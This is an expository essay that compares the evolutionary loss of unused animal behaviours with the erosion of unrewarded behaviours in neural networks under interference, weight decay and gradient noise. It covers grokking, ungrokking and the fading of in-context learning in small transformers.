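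Sharing nerve cells with behaviours still in use can protect an unused behaviour from loss. In crustaceans, the same nerve cells control several ways of chewing as well as swallowing, so a mutation that removed one of these behaviours would probably damage the others. The protection can be strong, as in male field crickets in Hawaii. A parasitic fly finds them by their song, and on several islands mutations have changed the wings of many males so that they can no longer sing. These males still rub their wings together. In one form of silent male, the effort had not declined after at least 50 generations, although the movement uses energy. The males make the movement regularly, so it cannot have survived because nothing triggered it. Rayner and colleagues suggest that it persists because other behaviours also use the nerve circuits that generate the rhythm.

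The silent crickets lost their song through changes to the wing, and that loss can itself protect the singing movements. The fly cannot find a silent male by his song, so that danger no longer selects against the movements. They still use energy, but their most dangerous consequence is gone. By the same logic, an island rattlesnake that has lost most of its rattle still shakes its tail when threatened. Behaviour may outlast anatomy partly because anatomy is easier to remove by evolution, and a population that loses only the anatomy gains most of the benefit of losing both.

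Learning and circumstance also slow selection down. Behaviour varies from day to day and with experience, so inherited differences usually account for less of the variation in behaviour than in body parts. When a fearful animal happens to act boldly, or a bold one has learned caution, selection acts on behaviour that doesn't match the animal's inherited tendency. Selection also cannot change a behaviour if animals don't inherit differences in it. Père David's deer still groom as though they had ticks after about 800 years in captivity with few or none. The whole species descends from 18 animals, which may have left too little variation for the habit to decline.

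None of these protections is reliable. Researchers hatched water fleas from eggs that had lain in lake sediment since periods of high and low fish predation. Six of ten clones from the period of heavy predation changed how they moved in relation to light when they smelled fish. Only one of ten did from about ten years after predation eased. The samples are small, and a difference that large would arise by chance about 6 per cent of the time, but the results suggest that a response can become rare quickly even though the animals show it only when they smell fish. Rayner and colleagues suggest that maintaining the ability to detect the smell may itself reduce fitness. In guppies, schooling as a defence against predators had not changed about 50 generations after researchers moved the fish to a safer stream, although the males had become more brightly coloured. Another guppy population lost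 some of its defensive behaviour over about 100 generations.

### Inherited loss and lack of experience

A population can appear to have lost a behaviour when its members have never needed it. Experience can restore such a behaviour, as it did for moose mothers when wolves returned, but a population that has lost the genes for it can recover it only through selection on whatever variation remains. When researchers raised guppies from dangerous and safe streams in the same laboratory, they found that many of the differences in defensive behaviour came from the environment where the fish had grown up.

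To separate inherited from learned responses, Rayner and colleagues recommend measuring a behaviour both in the wild and in animals whose families have spent at least one generation in the laboratory. A response that appears in animals with no experience of the predator must be inherited. According to Wildlife Australia's *Naive bilbies sniff out canine foe*, bilbies with no lifetime exposure to mammalian predators still held back from coming out fully when researchers put dog or dingo faeces nearby, but not when the faeces were from cats or rabbits. Dingoes have lived in Australia for thousands of years and cats for far less time, so the bilbies appear to have kept an old response to dingoes and never had one to cats.

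This result and the quoll result suggest opposite conclusions about how long an inherited fear lasts. The bilbies had little or no contact with predators in their own lifetimes, but we can't infer from this how many generations their ancestors had lived without them. The quolls had spent 13 generations on an island with no mammalian predators and severe competition for food.

Many field comparisons cannot show whether a difference between populations comes from inheritance or experience. *Predator Experience Shapes Behaviour* (Johnson, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compares stone wētā, large flightless insects, from two islands in a New Zealand lake. Conservationists released weka, a flightless bird that eats insects, on one island in 2004, and the other has no weka. In the laboratory, the researchers poked the insects gently with a glass rod until they defended themselves. Of the 31 insects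 from the island with weka, 26 (84 per cent) reacted to the first poke, against 58 per cent of the 36 from the other island. Insects from both islands used the same defences, such as raising their hind legs or fleeing, and did not differ in how quickly they hid or how much they moved.

The shift in threshold could come from genes or from a lifetime of avoiding weka, since the team tested only wild-caught insects. They also compared only one island of each kind, so another difference between the islands could be responsible. But the result shows that testing only whether a defence exists can miss a change. If the researchers had poked each insect ten times and recorded only whether it ever reacted, the two populations would have looked almost the same.

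Training is another way to test whether an animal still has an unused response, since the right experience should bring it back. Jolly, Webb and colleagues (2020), in *Training fails to elicit behavioral change in a marsupial*, tried this with captive-born quolls from the island population. They put a live dingo or domestic dog near the quolls while an electrified floor shocked them whenever they foraged. Afterwards the quolls avoided dingo scent no more than before. Ethical limits restricted the training, so it may have been too mild or of the wrong kind. The quolls may instead have lost the ability to recognise a predator, so that the shocks had no existing response to strengthen.

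## What gradient descent does to weights that nothing rewards

In all the biological cases, mutation could damage a trait whether or not the organism used it. But a neural network's weights change only through the training rule, so the arithmetic of a single training step shows most of what can happen to a behaviour that the new data never elicit.

### One training step

Take a model with two inputs, two weights and one output:

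*f* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂.

Suppose that earlier training produced an output of 1 in a situation where only the second input is present (*x*₁ = 0, *x*₂ = 1). The output there is simply *w*₂, so *w*₂ = 1, while *w*₁ is still 0. New training then supplies different examples, each with a target *y*. If the loss is half the squared error, ½(*f* − *y*)², the gradient for each weight is the error times that weight's input. One step changes the weights by

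Δ*w*₁ = −η(*f* − *y*)*x*₁ and Δ*w*₂ = −η(*f* − *y*)*x*₂,

where η is the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of the steps.

Suppose every new example has *x*₁ = 1, *x*₂ = 0 and a target of 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, *w*₁ moves from 0 to 0.1, then to 0.19, and approaches 1. The gradient for *w*₂ is the error times zero, so after a million steps *w*₂ is still exactly 1 and the old response is intact. In a population, neutral loss mutations become fixed at the rate *u*, but here the corresponding rate is zero.

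Suppose the new examples also contain some of the second input, with *x*₁ = 1, *x*₂ = 0.5 and a target of 0. The model's first output is 0.5, so the error is also 0.5. One step lowers *w*₂ to 0.975, and the old response falls with it, although no example contained the old situation. In general, a step on an input *a* changes the response to another input *b* by −η × error × (*a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂), where the sum in brackets measures how far the two inputs overlap. This effect is called interference and is the counterpart of pleiotropy.

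Interference in this model stops when the new examples have no error left, at *w*₁ = −0.4 and *w*₂ = 0.8, so the old response loses a fifth of its strength. Whether it weakens or strengthens depends on the new data. With a target of 1 instead of 0, the same overlap would have raised *w*₂ to 1.2.

### Interference in language models

The same rule applies to a network with billions of weights. A language model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that learning one token changes the log-probability of another prediction by approximately the learning rate times the overlap between the two gradients. The overlap is the two gradients multiplied weight by weight and summed. If it is negative, learning the new token makes the old prediction less likely.

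They distinguish two ways this damage builds up. In a collision, a few updates conflict strongly with an old prediction, while in erosion, many updates conflict weakly but in the same direction. They detect likely collisions from the squared length of the gradient at the model's output, which ranges from 0 to 2. The value is 1.96 if the model gives 99 per cent probability to one token and 1 per cent to the token that appears in the training text. It is 0.02 if the model gives the correct token 90 per cent and a single other token the rest. Leaving out the most extreme updates reduced collisions. To remedy erosion, they instead had to keep the format of the new answers separate from that of the old ones.

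Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, argue that training on an unrelated task can still change the weights that matter, because real updates are not random and an update that does not overlap with those weights at first can come to do so. If an update were a random change to a billion weights, only about a millionth of its squared length would lie along any particular 1,000 directions.

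Suppose, for example, that a model's output on a new task is *p*(1 + *q*), with a target of 1, and that an old behaviour depends on *q*. Both weights start at 0. The gradient for *q* is the error times *p*, so it is zero at the first step, and a test at that point for overlap between the new task and the old behaviour would find none. But as *p* grows, *q* gets a gradient too. If *t* is the learning rate times the number of steps, *p* grows at first like *t* and *q* like *t*²/2. By the time the model has fully learned the new task, *q* has reached 0.27. If the damage to the old behaviour rises with the square of *q*, early damage rises with the fourth power of *t*, so doubling the length of a short run multiplies the damage by 16. Springer and colleagues prove a fourth-power law of this kind for the early part of training, under conditions that include a curved loss that bends the training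 path towards the sensitive weights.

Their experiments support interference more clearly than this route. They fine-tuned two small language models on seven datasets and measured how far the weight changes lay along directions that matter for safe answers. When they trained all the weights, the datasets that made the models more harmful mostly had larger overlaps with those directions. They found no clear link with LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. The overlap score comes from the finished weight changes, so it cannot show whether an overlap was there from the start or appeared later, and computing the curvature directly required too much computation. The damage may also be uneven. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports that harmless fine-tuning disturbed the pathways for refusal in a model's last layers, while accuracy on science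 questions fell by only about 10 per cent.

### Weight decay as a running cost

In its usual form, weight decay multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ at each step, where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay. With a learning rate of 0.0001 and a decay of 0.1, an unused weight loses one part in 100,000 per step. It halves in ln 2/0.00001 steps, or about 69,000, and after a million steps less than 0.005 per cent of it remains.

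Fine-tuning usually uses a smaller learning rate and weight decay, and far fewer steps. With a learning rate of 0.00001 and a decay of 0.01, an unused weight loses one part in ten million per step, so 5,000 steps shrink it by about 0.05 per cent. Halving it would take 6.9 million steps.

A behaviour often depends on a chain of weights in successive layers, and its strength is then proportional to their product. If *k* weights in the chain are unused, the product shrinks *k* times as fast. At the pretraining settings, a behaviour with three unused weights in its chain halves in strength in about 23,000 steps, and one with ten in about 6,900. In the fine-tuning run, even the ten-weight chain loses only 0.5 per cent. Many networks also rescale the signal between layers. This can offset part of the shrinkage until the signal becomes extremely small.

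Rounding can cancel decay this weak. A common 16-bit number format rounds away changes smaller than about 0.2 to 0.4 per cent of a weight's value, so an unused weight stored only in that format would never shrink. Developers avoid this by keeping a 32-bit master copy of the weights. *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (2026) describes what happens when robot-control models are fine-tuned without one.

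Weight decay also shrinks useful weights, but the gradient counteracts it. Suppose a weight's best value is 1, and moving it to *w* raises the loss by ½*h*(*w* − 1)². Under plain gradient descent with weight decay λ, the weight settles at *w* = *h*/(*h* + λ). If λ = 0.1, a weight with *h* = 10 settles at 0.99, one with *h* = 0.1 at 0.5, and one with *h* = 0.001 at 0.01. A weight that is still slightly useful can therefore lose almost all its size. In the population of 100,000 described in the first section, by contrast, a remaining benefit of one part in ten thousand was enough to preserve a trait.

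Rare words provide a test. *The Fair Language Model Paradox* (2024) compares several versions of a 270-million-weight language model trained with different amounts of weight decay. Stronger decay significantly raised the loss on rare tokens and left the loss on frequent ones largely unaffected. The average loss barely reflected this increase, because rare tokens contribute little to it.

### Tokens that never appear

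Most weights in a language model take part in processing every token, so few are as isolated as *w*₂ in the first example. The input table is an exception because it holds a separate row of numbers for each token, and a training step uses only the rows of the tokens in that batch. Developers often build the list of tokens from different text than they train on, which leaves some tokens with no training examples. Land and Bartolo (2024) point out in *Fishing for Magikarp* that if a model has separate input and output tables, only weight decay affects the input row of an absent token. But training updates every row of the output table, because each prediction spreads probability over all tokens.

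Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models*, tested this on OLMoE, an open model whose training data are public. Given its learning-rate schedule and a decay of 0.1, an unused row should have shrunk by a factor of about e^26 to e^27, or roughly 38 halvings. The model had 251 rows close to zero, and 250 of them had lengths between 3.23 and 3.50 trillionths, which agrees very well with the formula for a real training run. None of the 251 tokens appeared in a sample of 364 million training tokens, while every token that did appear had a row with a length between 0.11 and 0.60. The sample does not show how often a token must appear to keep its row, because the full run used 5.13 trillion tokens, and a token that appeared once in the sample probably appeared about 14,000 times in training.

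Some models use a single table for input and output, so updates from the output side keep an absent token's row at a normal size. Liu and colleagues searched 291 published models for near-zero rows that ordinary text could still call up. They found them in 67 of the 190 models with separate tables and in none of the 101 with a shared table. This is a very simple form of buttressing pleiotropy.

Even a row of the input table that has shrunk a trillionfold can recover. When Liu and colleagues trained one model further on Telugu text, the near-zero rows caused gradients so large that the software's total overflowed to infinity. The software then scaled every gradient in that batch to zero, so the model learned nothing on about 20 per cent of steps and the rows stayed near zero. After they limited the input table's gradients separately, each near-zero row grew large enough to stop causing the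 overflow the first time it came up. This problem affects certain gated designs, not ordinary transformers in the middle of a text.

### A gradient that opposes the behaviour

Weights shrink far faster when the new data penalise the behaviour they support than when only weight decay acts on them. Most developers of language models use a version of the Adam optimiser, which divides a running average of each weight's recent gradients by a running measure of their size. When a gradient keeps the same sign and size, this ratio is about 1, so the weight moves by about one learning rate per step. At a learning rate of 0.0001, a weight of 0.01 reaches zero in about 100 steps, whereas weight decay of 0.1 takes 69,000 steps to halve it.

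Under Adam, a weak but consistent gradient moves a weight as fast as a strong one. In a population under reversed selection, by contrast, halving the advantage of losing a trait doubles the time the loss takes to spread. Occasional opposition is also effective under Adam. If only one batch in a hundred opposes the behaviour and the others do not touch the weight, each opposing batch moves it by about ten learning rates. A weight that starts 100 learning rates from zero then takes about 1,000 steps to reach it, rather than the 10,000 it would take if each opposing batch moved it by one learning rate.

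The same rescaling can harm a response that training rewards only rarely. Each batch without a rare token pushes the token's probability down slightly, and each batch with it pushes the probability up a lot. Adam's running measure of gradient size falls between the token's appearances, so Adam enlarges the small downward steps and then shrinks the upward one. In the small language model studied in *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* (2026), this left rare tokens with less probability than their true frequency when the running measure covered about 20 steps, but the bias was too small to detect when it covered about 1,000.

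### Where random movement comes from

Developers rarely compute the gradient over all the training data. They estimate it at each step from a random batch of examples, and the estimate varies from batch to batch. This variation is the noise in stochastic gradient descent, and it affects the weights more when the learning rate is higher or the batch is smaller.

The noise consists of differences between the gradients of individual examples, so it does not affect a weight that has a zero gradient on every example, such as *w*₂ when *x*₂ is always zero. The noise also vanishes if the model fits every example exactly. Language models never fit ordinary text exactly, because the next word is not fully predictable.

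Mutation affects every gene, and training a network by mutation would likewise affect every weight. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, analysed training by small random changes to the weights, each accepted or rejected according to its effect on the loss. In the limit of very small changes, this is equivalent to gradient descent with Gaussian white noise, which reaches every weight whether or not the data use it. Batch noise would not move an unused weight, but if white noise moved it by about 0.0001 per step, the weight would typically end up 0.1 away from its starting value after a million steps.

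Batch noise can, however, move weights that the data do use without changing performance on the task. Suppose that the output is *a* × *b*, and that the targets vary randomly around 1. Every pair of weights whose product is 1 is then an equally good solution, including *a* = 2 with *b* = 0.5. A step with error *e* changes *a* by −η*eb* and *b* by −η*ea*, and multiplying out gives

new (*a*² − *b*²) = old (*a*² − *b*²) × (1 − η²*e*²).

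The imbalance between the weights shrinks at every step where the error is not zero, whatever its sign, so the weights drift towards *a* = *b* = 1. Researchers call this the flattest solution because the loss there is least sensitive to small changes in the weights. If an unrewarded behaviour depended on *a* alone, it would lose half its strength during this drift, and this would not show up in the training loss.

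The drift is slow at the learning rates used for language models because its speed depends on the square of the learning rate. With errors of about 1, the imbalance halves in about 6,900 steps at a learning rate of 0.01 and about 69 million steps at 0.0001. These figures are for plain gradient descent, and Adam would give different ones.

### Does noise favour simpler solutions?

Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Collapse*, describe how noise can remove whole neurons, the units that make up a network's layers. In common network designs, a neuron whose incoming and outgoing weights are all zero receives no gradient and stays at zero. Close to that state, both the gradient and the noise are proportional to the weights, so each step multiplies them by a random factor. This tends to shrink the weights even when rises and falls are equally large, since a 10 per cent rise followed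 by a 10 per cent fall leaves 99 per cent, and a hundred such pairs leave 37 per cent. A neuron escapes if its usefulness makes it grow faster than half the variance of the noise. Otherwise its weights collapse to zero, even if it was slightly useful, much as genetic drift can fix a slightly harmful mutation. Chen and colleagues also found vanishing and redundant neurons in trained networks.

*Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) examines when noise affects which solution a network reaches. Yang, Zhang and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten digits, copied it at various times, and continued training each copy on the full data, without noise. Each copy settled into the nearest solution. Copies made later ended in flatter solutions with a lower loss on new images. After a certain point, all the copies misclassified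 nearly the same images, so the network had stopped moving between solutions. Stronger noise postponed that point and led to flatter solutions, though test accuracy varied little in this small task.

Pashakhanloo and Koulakov (2023), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network*, show that a network's internal responses can keep changing after its loss has reached a minimum, more slowly for inputs it receives often. Pashakhanloo (2025), in *Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations*, traced much of this drift to parts of the data that the network has learned to ignore. Once a network has learned its task, inputs with only relevant features or only irrelevant features cause no change. Inputs that mix the two push the weights slightly off the solution, and these pushes add up to a random rotation of the internal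 responses. The drift rate rose with the amount and variety of irrelevant data in all four kinds of network he studied. In the cases he solved exactly, it also scaled with the cube of the learning rate, so a tenfold cut in the learning rate slows the drift a thousandfold per step.

Other results give noise a smaller role. Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, studied networks that learn features one after another, from strongest to weakest. The noise along a feature peaked before the network had fully learned it, then fell to zero unless the targets were noisy. This noise slowed learning but did not change the order in which the network learned the features. *Beyond Implicit Bias* (2023) compares training with repeated passes over a fixed dataset, where noise can affect the final result, with training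 that uses each example once. When each example was used once, a network that switched from high to low noise soon had much the same loss and outputs as one trained with low noise from the start. Pretraining on very large collections of text is closer to this single-use training.

Training does not always prefer simple solutions either. *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (2026) argues that noisy training prefers, among equally good solutions, those where the gradient varies least between examples, and that this preference disappears if each step uses all the data. Such solutions are often, but not always, flatter. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), a review, likewise says that the preference for flatter or simpler solutions depends on the model. All these studies followed tasks that training still rewarded. Two networks that agree on such a task can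 still differ on inputs missing from the training data, which is where an unrewarded disposition would appear.

### Long pretraining and short fine-tuning

The table compares the effects under Adam on a weight of 0.01. Pretraining here means a million steps with a learning rate of 0.0001 and a decay of 0.1. Fine-tuning means 5,000 steps with a learning rate of 0.00001 and a decay of 0.01. The middle row assumes that the weight's gradient is pure noise, so each step is as likely to raise the weight as to lower it.

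| Effect on a weight of 0.01 | Long pretraining | Short fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay, if no example touches the weight | shrinks to about 0.0000005 | shrinks by 0.000005 |
| Batch noise, if examples touch the weight but do not favour any value | wanders within about 0.02 of zero | moves by about 0.0007 |
| A steady gradient from the new data | reaches the value that the new data favour | moves by up to 0.05 |

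In long pretraining, weight decay should determine what finally happens to a behaviour that the data no longer reward. Interference can damage the behaviour sooner, but it weakens as the model fits the newer data, while decay continues at every step. Noise keeps the weight in the middle row at a normal size, but the weight's original value still fades with the same half-life of 69,000 steps, and random values replace it. Survival should depend mainly on sharing weights with something useful, as the input rows do in models with a shared table. Those rows are also the only direct evidence here. Pretraining data are so varied that few other behaviours lose their reward completely, and most that do share weights with the rest of the model.

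In short fine-tuning runs, interference should have a much larger effect than decay or noise. A steady gradient can move a weight 10,000 times as far as decay does, and about 70 times as far as noise. Most fine-tuning gradients are less steady, but a behaviour may also depend on thousands of weights that all shift slightly in the same harmful direction. With LoRA, decay does not weaken the old behaviour, because it acts only on the added weights and pulls the model back towards its original state.

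A developer can easily test these predictions by changing one cause at a time. If a disposition fades during fine-tuning, setting weight decay to zero should make almost no difference, but switching to data whose gradients overlap less with the disposition should preserve much of it.

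## Small networks that lose a solution they had learned

The estimates in that table come from the training rule alone. Researchers can check them in networks small enough to analyze in detail, where they know which ability the network has learned and can measure it throughout training. Two such abilities, a general rule for a kind of arithmetic and the use of examples in the prompt, have disappeared in experiments while training continued.

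### A rule that makes memorised answers redundant

Modular addition means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number. If that number is 113, then 100 + 50 gives 37, and there are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions. For *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network used for language models, on 30 per cent of these questions and tested them on the rest. The networks soon answered all the training questions correctly but did badly on the others, because they had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, their accuracy on unseen questions rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this late improvement grokking.

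Nanda and colleagues worked out the rule that one network had learned for adding two numbers. It turns each number into a position on a circle, adds them by rotating around the circle, and reads off the answer. It does this at five rotation speeds, or frequencies. Memorised answers have no such regular structure, so the researchers could measure the two solutions separately. They deleted the five frequencies from the network's outputs to see how well it did without the rule, and deleted everything else to see how well it did with the rule alone.

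The network memorised its training data in the first 1,400 passes. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, the rule gradually took over from memorisation on the training questions, with no visible change in accuracy on unseen ones. Test accuracy jumped only after that, as the remaining memorisation disappeared between passes 9,400 and 14,000. Nanda and colleagues call this last phase cleanup and attribute it to weight decay, since the completed rule answered the training questions with smaller weights.

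The speed of cleanup fits that explanation. Nanda and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1, so a weight that no gradient supports halves in about 690 steps, a hundred times faster than at the pretraining settings used in the previous section. Over the 4,600 steps of cleanup, such a weight would shrink to about 1 per cent of its size. Every step used all the training data, so batch noise cannot have contributed.

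Cleanup closely resembles the loss of shells in Darwin's parasitic barnacles. In the network, the rule made the memorised answers redundant, and weight decay penalised the weights that stored them. The finished network's outputs still contained a small component outside the five frequencies. When Nanda and colleagues deleted it, the network's loss, already tiny, fell by another 70 per cent. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) reports that networks trained on other operations from the same mathematical family also lost their memorised solutions.

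### Circuit efficiency

The network gives each possible answer a score, called a logit, and the loss falls as the correct answer's logit gets further ahead of the others. So even when a network answers every training question correctly, the gradient keeps enlarging its weights to widen the lead, while weight decay shrinks them. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) argue that the balance between these two pressures determines which solution survives. They call the part of a network that carries out one method a circuit, and call a circuit efficient if it produces large logits from small weights. If two circuits both answer the training questions, training can lower the total penalty by strengthening the efficient one and weakening the other. Grokking occurs when the general rule is more efficient than memorisation but takes longer to learn.

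Their simplified model shows what can happen to the loser. Suppose the rule contributes *w*_G to the correct logit and memorisation contributes *w*_M. On training questions, only the sum of the two matters. The weight penalty is proportional to

*P*_G² × *w*_G^(2/κ) + *P*_M² × *w*_M^(2/κ),

where *P*_G and *P*_M are the sizes of the weights that each circuit needs for a logit of 1, and κ is roughly the number of layers. Let *P*_G be 1 and *P*_M be 2, so that memorisation is less efficient, and let the two contributions add up to 1. With κ = 1, the penalty is lowest when the rule supplies 0.8 and memorisation 0.2, so memorisation survives as a vestige. With κ = 3, that mixture has a penalty of 2.2, whereas the rule alone has a penalty of 1, so memorisation should vanish.

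Efficiency also depends on the amount of data, because a memorising circuit has to store every new answer, while the rule works for new questions without changing. Varma and colleagues tested this on networks that used only one method. They got pure memorisation by training on random answers, which no rule can predict, and the rule alone by training on large data sets and checking that nearly all of the output came from the circular method. As the data set grew, memorising networks needed larger weights to produce the same logits, but networks with the rule did not. Efficiency varied widely between random starting points, and the best memorising circuits were more efficient than some of the circuits for the rule.

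### Ungrokking

Memorisation should therefore be the more efficient solution below some critical data size. Varma and colleagues predicted that a network that had learned the rule would lose it if they continued training it on fewer examples than this. They called this loss ungrokking and then looked for it.

The researchers first trained networks on all 12,769 questions until every answer was correct, then continued training on subsets of seven sizes, from 390 to 1,494 questions, with ten runs for each size. The networks kept answering every remaining training question correctly. Accuracy on the full set stayed high for the larger subsets and fell to nearly zero for the smallest. With subsets of around 800 to 1,000 questions, or 6 to 8 per cent of the total, some networks had about 70 per cent accuracy on the full set.

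This is a very pure case of relaxed selection. The researchers only removed questions, so no new examples could interfere with the rule, and the rule still answered all the remaining questions correctly. The network lost the rule because the questions that only the rule could answer were gone, and a more efficient method was good enough for the others.

Varma and colleagues also predicted that the strength of weight decay would not affect the final accuracy, because stronger decay raises the penalty on both circuits in the same proportion. The curves for different strengths were nearly identical. The researchers saw ungrokking on nine further tasks, and in most of them the strength of weight decay did not change the turning point. These results support the efficiency account, but the experiments varied the strength of the penalty and do not show what would happen without one.

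The networks therefore lost the rule because training penalized its weights and they had another way to answer the remaining questions. Without that alternative, the gradient would have kept the rule's weights from shrinking away. Random movement is an unlikely explanation because each step again used all the training data, and the networks consistently lost the rule when the training set was small enough.

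The nearest biological case is the loss of ribose use in *E. coli*, where keeping the ability was also a disadvantage. But training on the full data set has no counterpart to genetic drift, so even a very small difference in efficiency can eventually decide the outcome. The bacteria deleted genes, while the network had to learn a new solution as it lost the old one.

Varma and colleagues concluded that a single critical size is an oversimplification, because a network's starting point and course of training affect which circuits it finds. When they trained networks from random weights on 1,500 to 2,050 questions, some stayed at middling accuracy for millions of passes before they generalised fully. One run that ended at about 70 per cent accuracy had roughly 2,000 questions, at least twice as many as the networks that fell to that level after learning the rule. A network that has already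 learned the rule can therefore keep it on less data than a new network needs to find it.

Published thresholds also depend on how long researchers train the network. *When Data Falls Short* (Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi, 2025) puts the threshold at about 25 per cent of the questions, or around 3,200 for the number 113, using runs of 15,000 to 30,000 passes. Varma and colleagues describe a network that generalised after training on only 12 per cent of the questions, but it took 18 million passes. The 25 per cent figure is probably the least data that works within a short run, not the point at which memorisation becomes more efficient.

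### The dispute over weight size

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* and the cleanup result both date from 2023. Researchers have since confirmed part of the explanation and disputed another part. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, still describes ungrokking as a successful prediction of the efficiency account. In *To Grok Grokking* (2026), Xu, Vardi and Safran proved that grokking occurs in a much simpler setting, a linear model trained with weight decay, and that the choice of training settings can lengthen or eliminate the delay before the model generalizes.

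But weight decay is not always necessary for a network to generalise late. Varma and colleagues called this the biggest limitation of their explanation, and suggested that gradient descent has some other tendency towards efficient solutions. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) cites experiments in which networks grokked modular addition without weight decay while their weights grew. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) gives a reason why many earlier networks failed to grok without it. Once a network gets every training example right, it can keep lowering its loss by scaling up its logits, until rounding errors interfere with training. Weight decay may help partly by preventing this.

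*When Data Falls Short* goes further and claims to refute the idea that cleanup by weight decay drives grokking, but its evidence is too weak for that. The networks that generalised without weight decay were trained with distillation, in which a network learns to match the output probabilities of one that has already learned a related task. Without distillation or weight decay, the networks had not generalised after 15,000 passes.

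Other studies have tried to separate the effect of weight size from the effects of things that usually change with it. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) tracked 20 training runs, 14 of which had a real delay between memorising and generalising. In all 14, the weights were smaller at generalisation than at memorisation, and the runs whose weights shrank faster generalised sooner. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) argues that the overall size of the weights causes the length of the delay. *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay* (2026) gave some runs extra training on the structure of the task, and some of these generalised early. It then imposed the same changes in weight size on 15 ordinary runs, and none of them generalised. This shows that something other than weight size produced the early generalisation.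 It does not show what small weights would do, because the extra training had made the weights two to three times larger than usual.

*Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) reports that networks trained without weight decay can also lose a general solution. The networks generalised and then, after about 10 million steps, stopped generalising, although the training data had not changed. The cause might be continued growth of the weights, or slow random movement among solutions that fit the training data equally well. If it is random movement, this would be the closest counterpart here to the neutral loss of sporulation in *Bacillus*, but that has not been shown.

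Changing the task can remove a learned solution much faster. Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi took a network that had learned addition modulo 113 and trained it on addition modulo 107. It learned the new task quickly and lost the old one almost at once. With distillation, it learned the new task and kept nearly perfect accuracy on the old one. Interference from the new answers caused the loss, which did not require a more efficient substitute or thousands of steps of decay.

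### In-context learning that fades

Language models can learn a task from examples in the prompt without any change to their weights, which researchers call in-context learning. For instance, if a prompt pairs invented words with meanings, the model can use those pairs to answer a question about one of the words. A model can also answer from associations stored in its weights, which researchers call in-weights learning.

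Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, designed a task that a network could solve in two ways. The network saw eight images of handwritten characters, each with a numerical label, and then had to label a ninth image. Three of the eight images showed the same character as the ninth, so the network could copy the label from a matching image. Each character also kept the same label throughout training, so the network could instead learn the labels of all 1,600 characters.

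The test of in-context learning replaced the labels with 0 and 1, assigned at random in each prompt, so a network that relied on stored labels would be right only half the time. The test of in-weights learning used eight examples that did not include the ninth character.

An earlier study of the same task had stopped after 500,000 steps, while in-context learning was still improving. Singh and colleagues trained for up to 50 million steps and found that in-context learning peaked some time after 500,000 steps, then faded towards chance. The training loss kept falling during the fade, so a developer watching only the loss would not have noticed it. Singh and colleagues then varied the network and the data to see what affected the fading.

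| Change to the network or data | Effect on in-context learning |
|---|---|
| More layers | no consistent effect |
| Wider layers | higher peak, slower fading |
| More characters | higher peak, slower fading |
| More images of each character, from 10 to 20 | higher peak, faster fading |
| Some characters much more common than others | later peak, slower fading |
| A few characters dominating the data | never appeared |
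| Moderate penalty on large weights | no fading within the run |
| Stronger penalty on large weights | fading returned |

Other runs used inputs from the token tables of LLaMA language models instead of images. In-context learning did not always appear in these runs, but whenever it did, it faded, and sooner than with the images.

Without a weight penalty, answers stored in the weights replaced in-context learning. With a moderate penalty, in-context learning persisted and in-weights learning faded, the opposite of what ungrokking might suggest. Singh and colleagues inferred that in-context learning needed smaller weights, so the network lost it when large weights were not penalized. Varma and colleagues suggested that circuit efficiency explains this too, since in-context learning is a general method and weight decay should preserve such methods when there is enough data. Weight decay can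 therefore protect a general ability when the alternative needs larger weights and remove it when the alternative needs smaller ones.

Cost therefore does not explain the fading. Random movement doesn't either, since in-context learning consistently faded across different starting weights and data sets. Competition with the stored answers is the best explanation. The fading was slower in wider networks, which have more room for both methods. When Singh and colleagues trained networks on data that only one method could solve, extra width consistently helped in-weights learning but not in-context learning, so the slower fading probably came from less competition. Penalising only the layers thought to store associations also reduced the fading, but penalising only the attention layers, which move information between positions in the prompt, did not.

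Competition does not explain why the stored answers won. Singh and colleagues proposed that matching two different images of the same character is always slightly inexact, while a stored association can become more and more precise. The loss keeps rewarding greater confidence after every answer is correct, so a small difference in precision continues to matter.

### Competition and cooperation

*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025), a later study by some of the same researchers, reproduced the fading in a network with only two attention layers, trained on 12,800 characters with two labelled images per prompt. It also corrected part of the earlier account by showing that the method that replaced in-context learning was not pure recall. The network had learned which label belonged to each character, but it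 still needed the correct label to be somewhere in the prompt, even next to the wrong image. Without it, the network did barely better than chance.

Swapping the two labels in the prompt showed which method dominated. A network that learns from the prompt follows the swap, while one that uses the hybrid method gives the original label. Between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences, both methods were present, and the balance shifted gradually toward the hybrid method.

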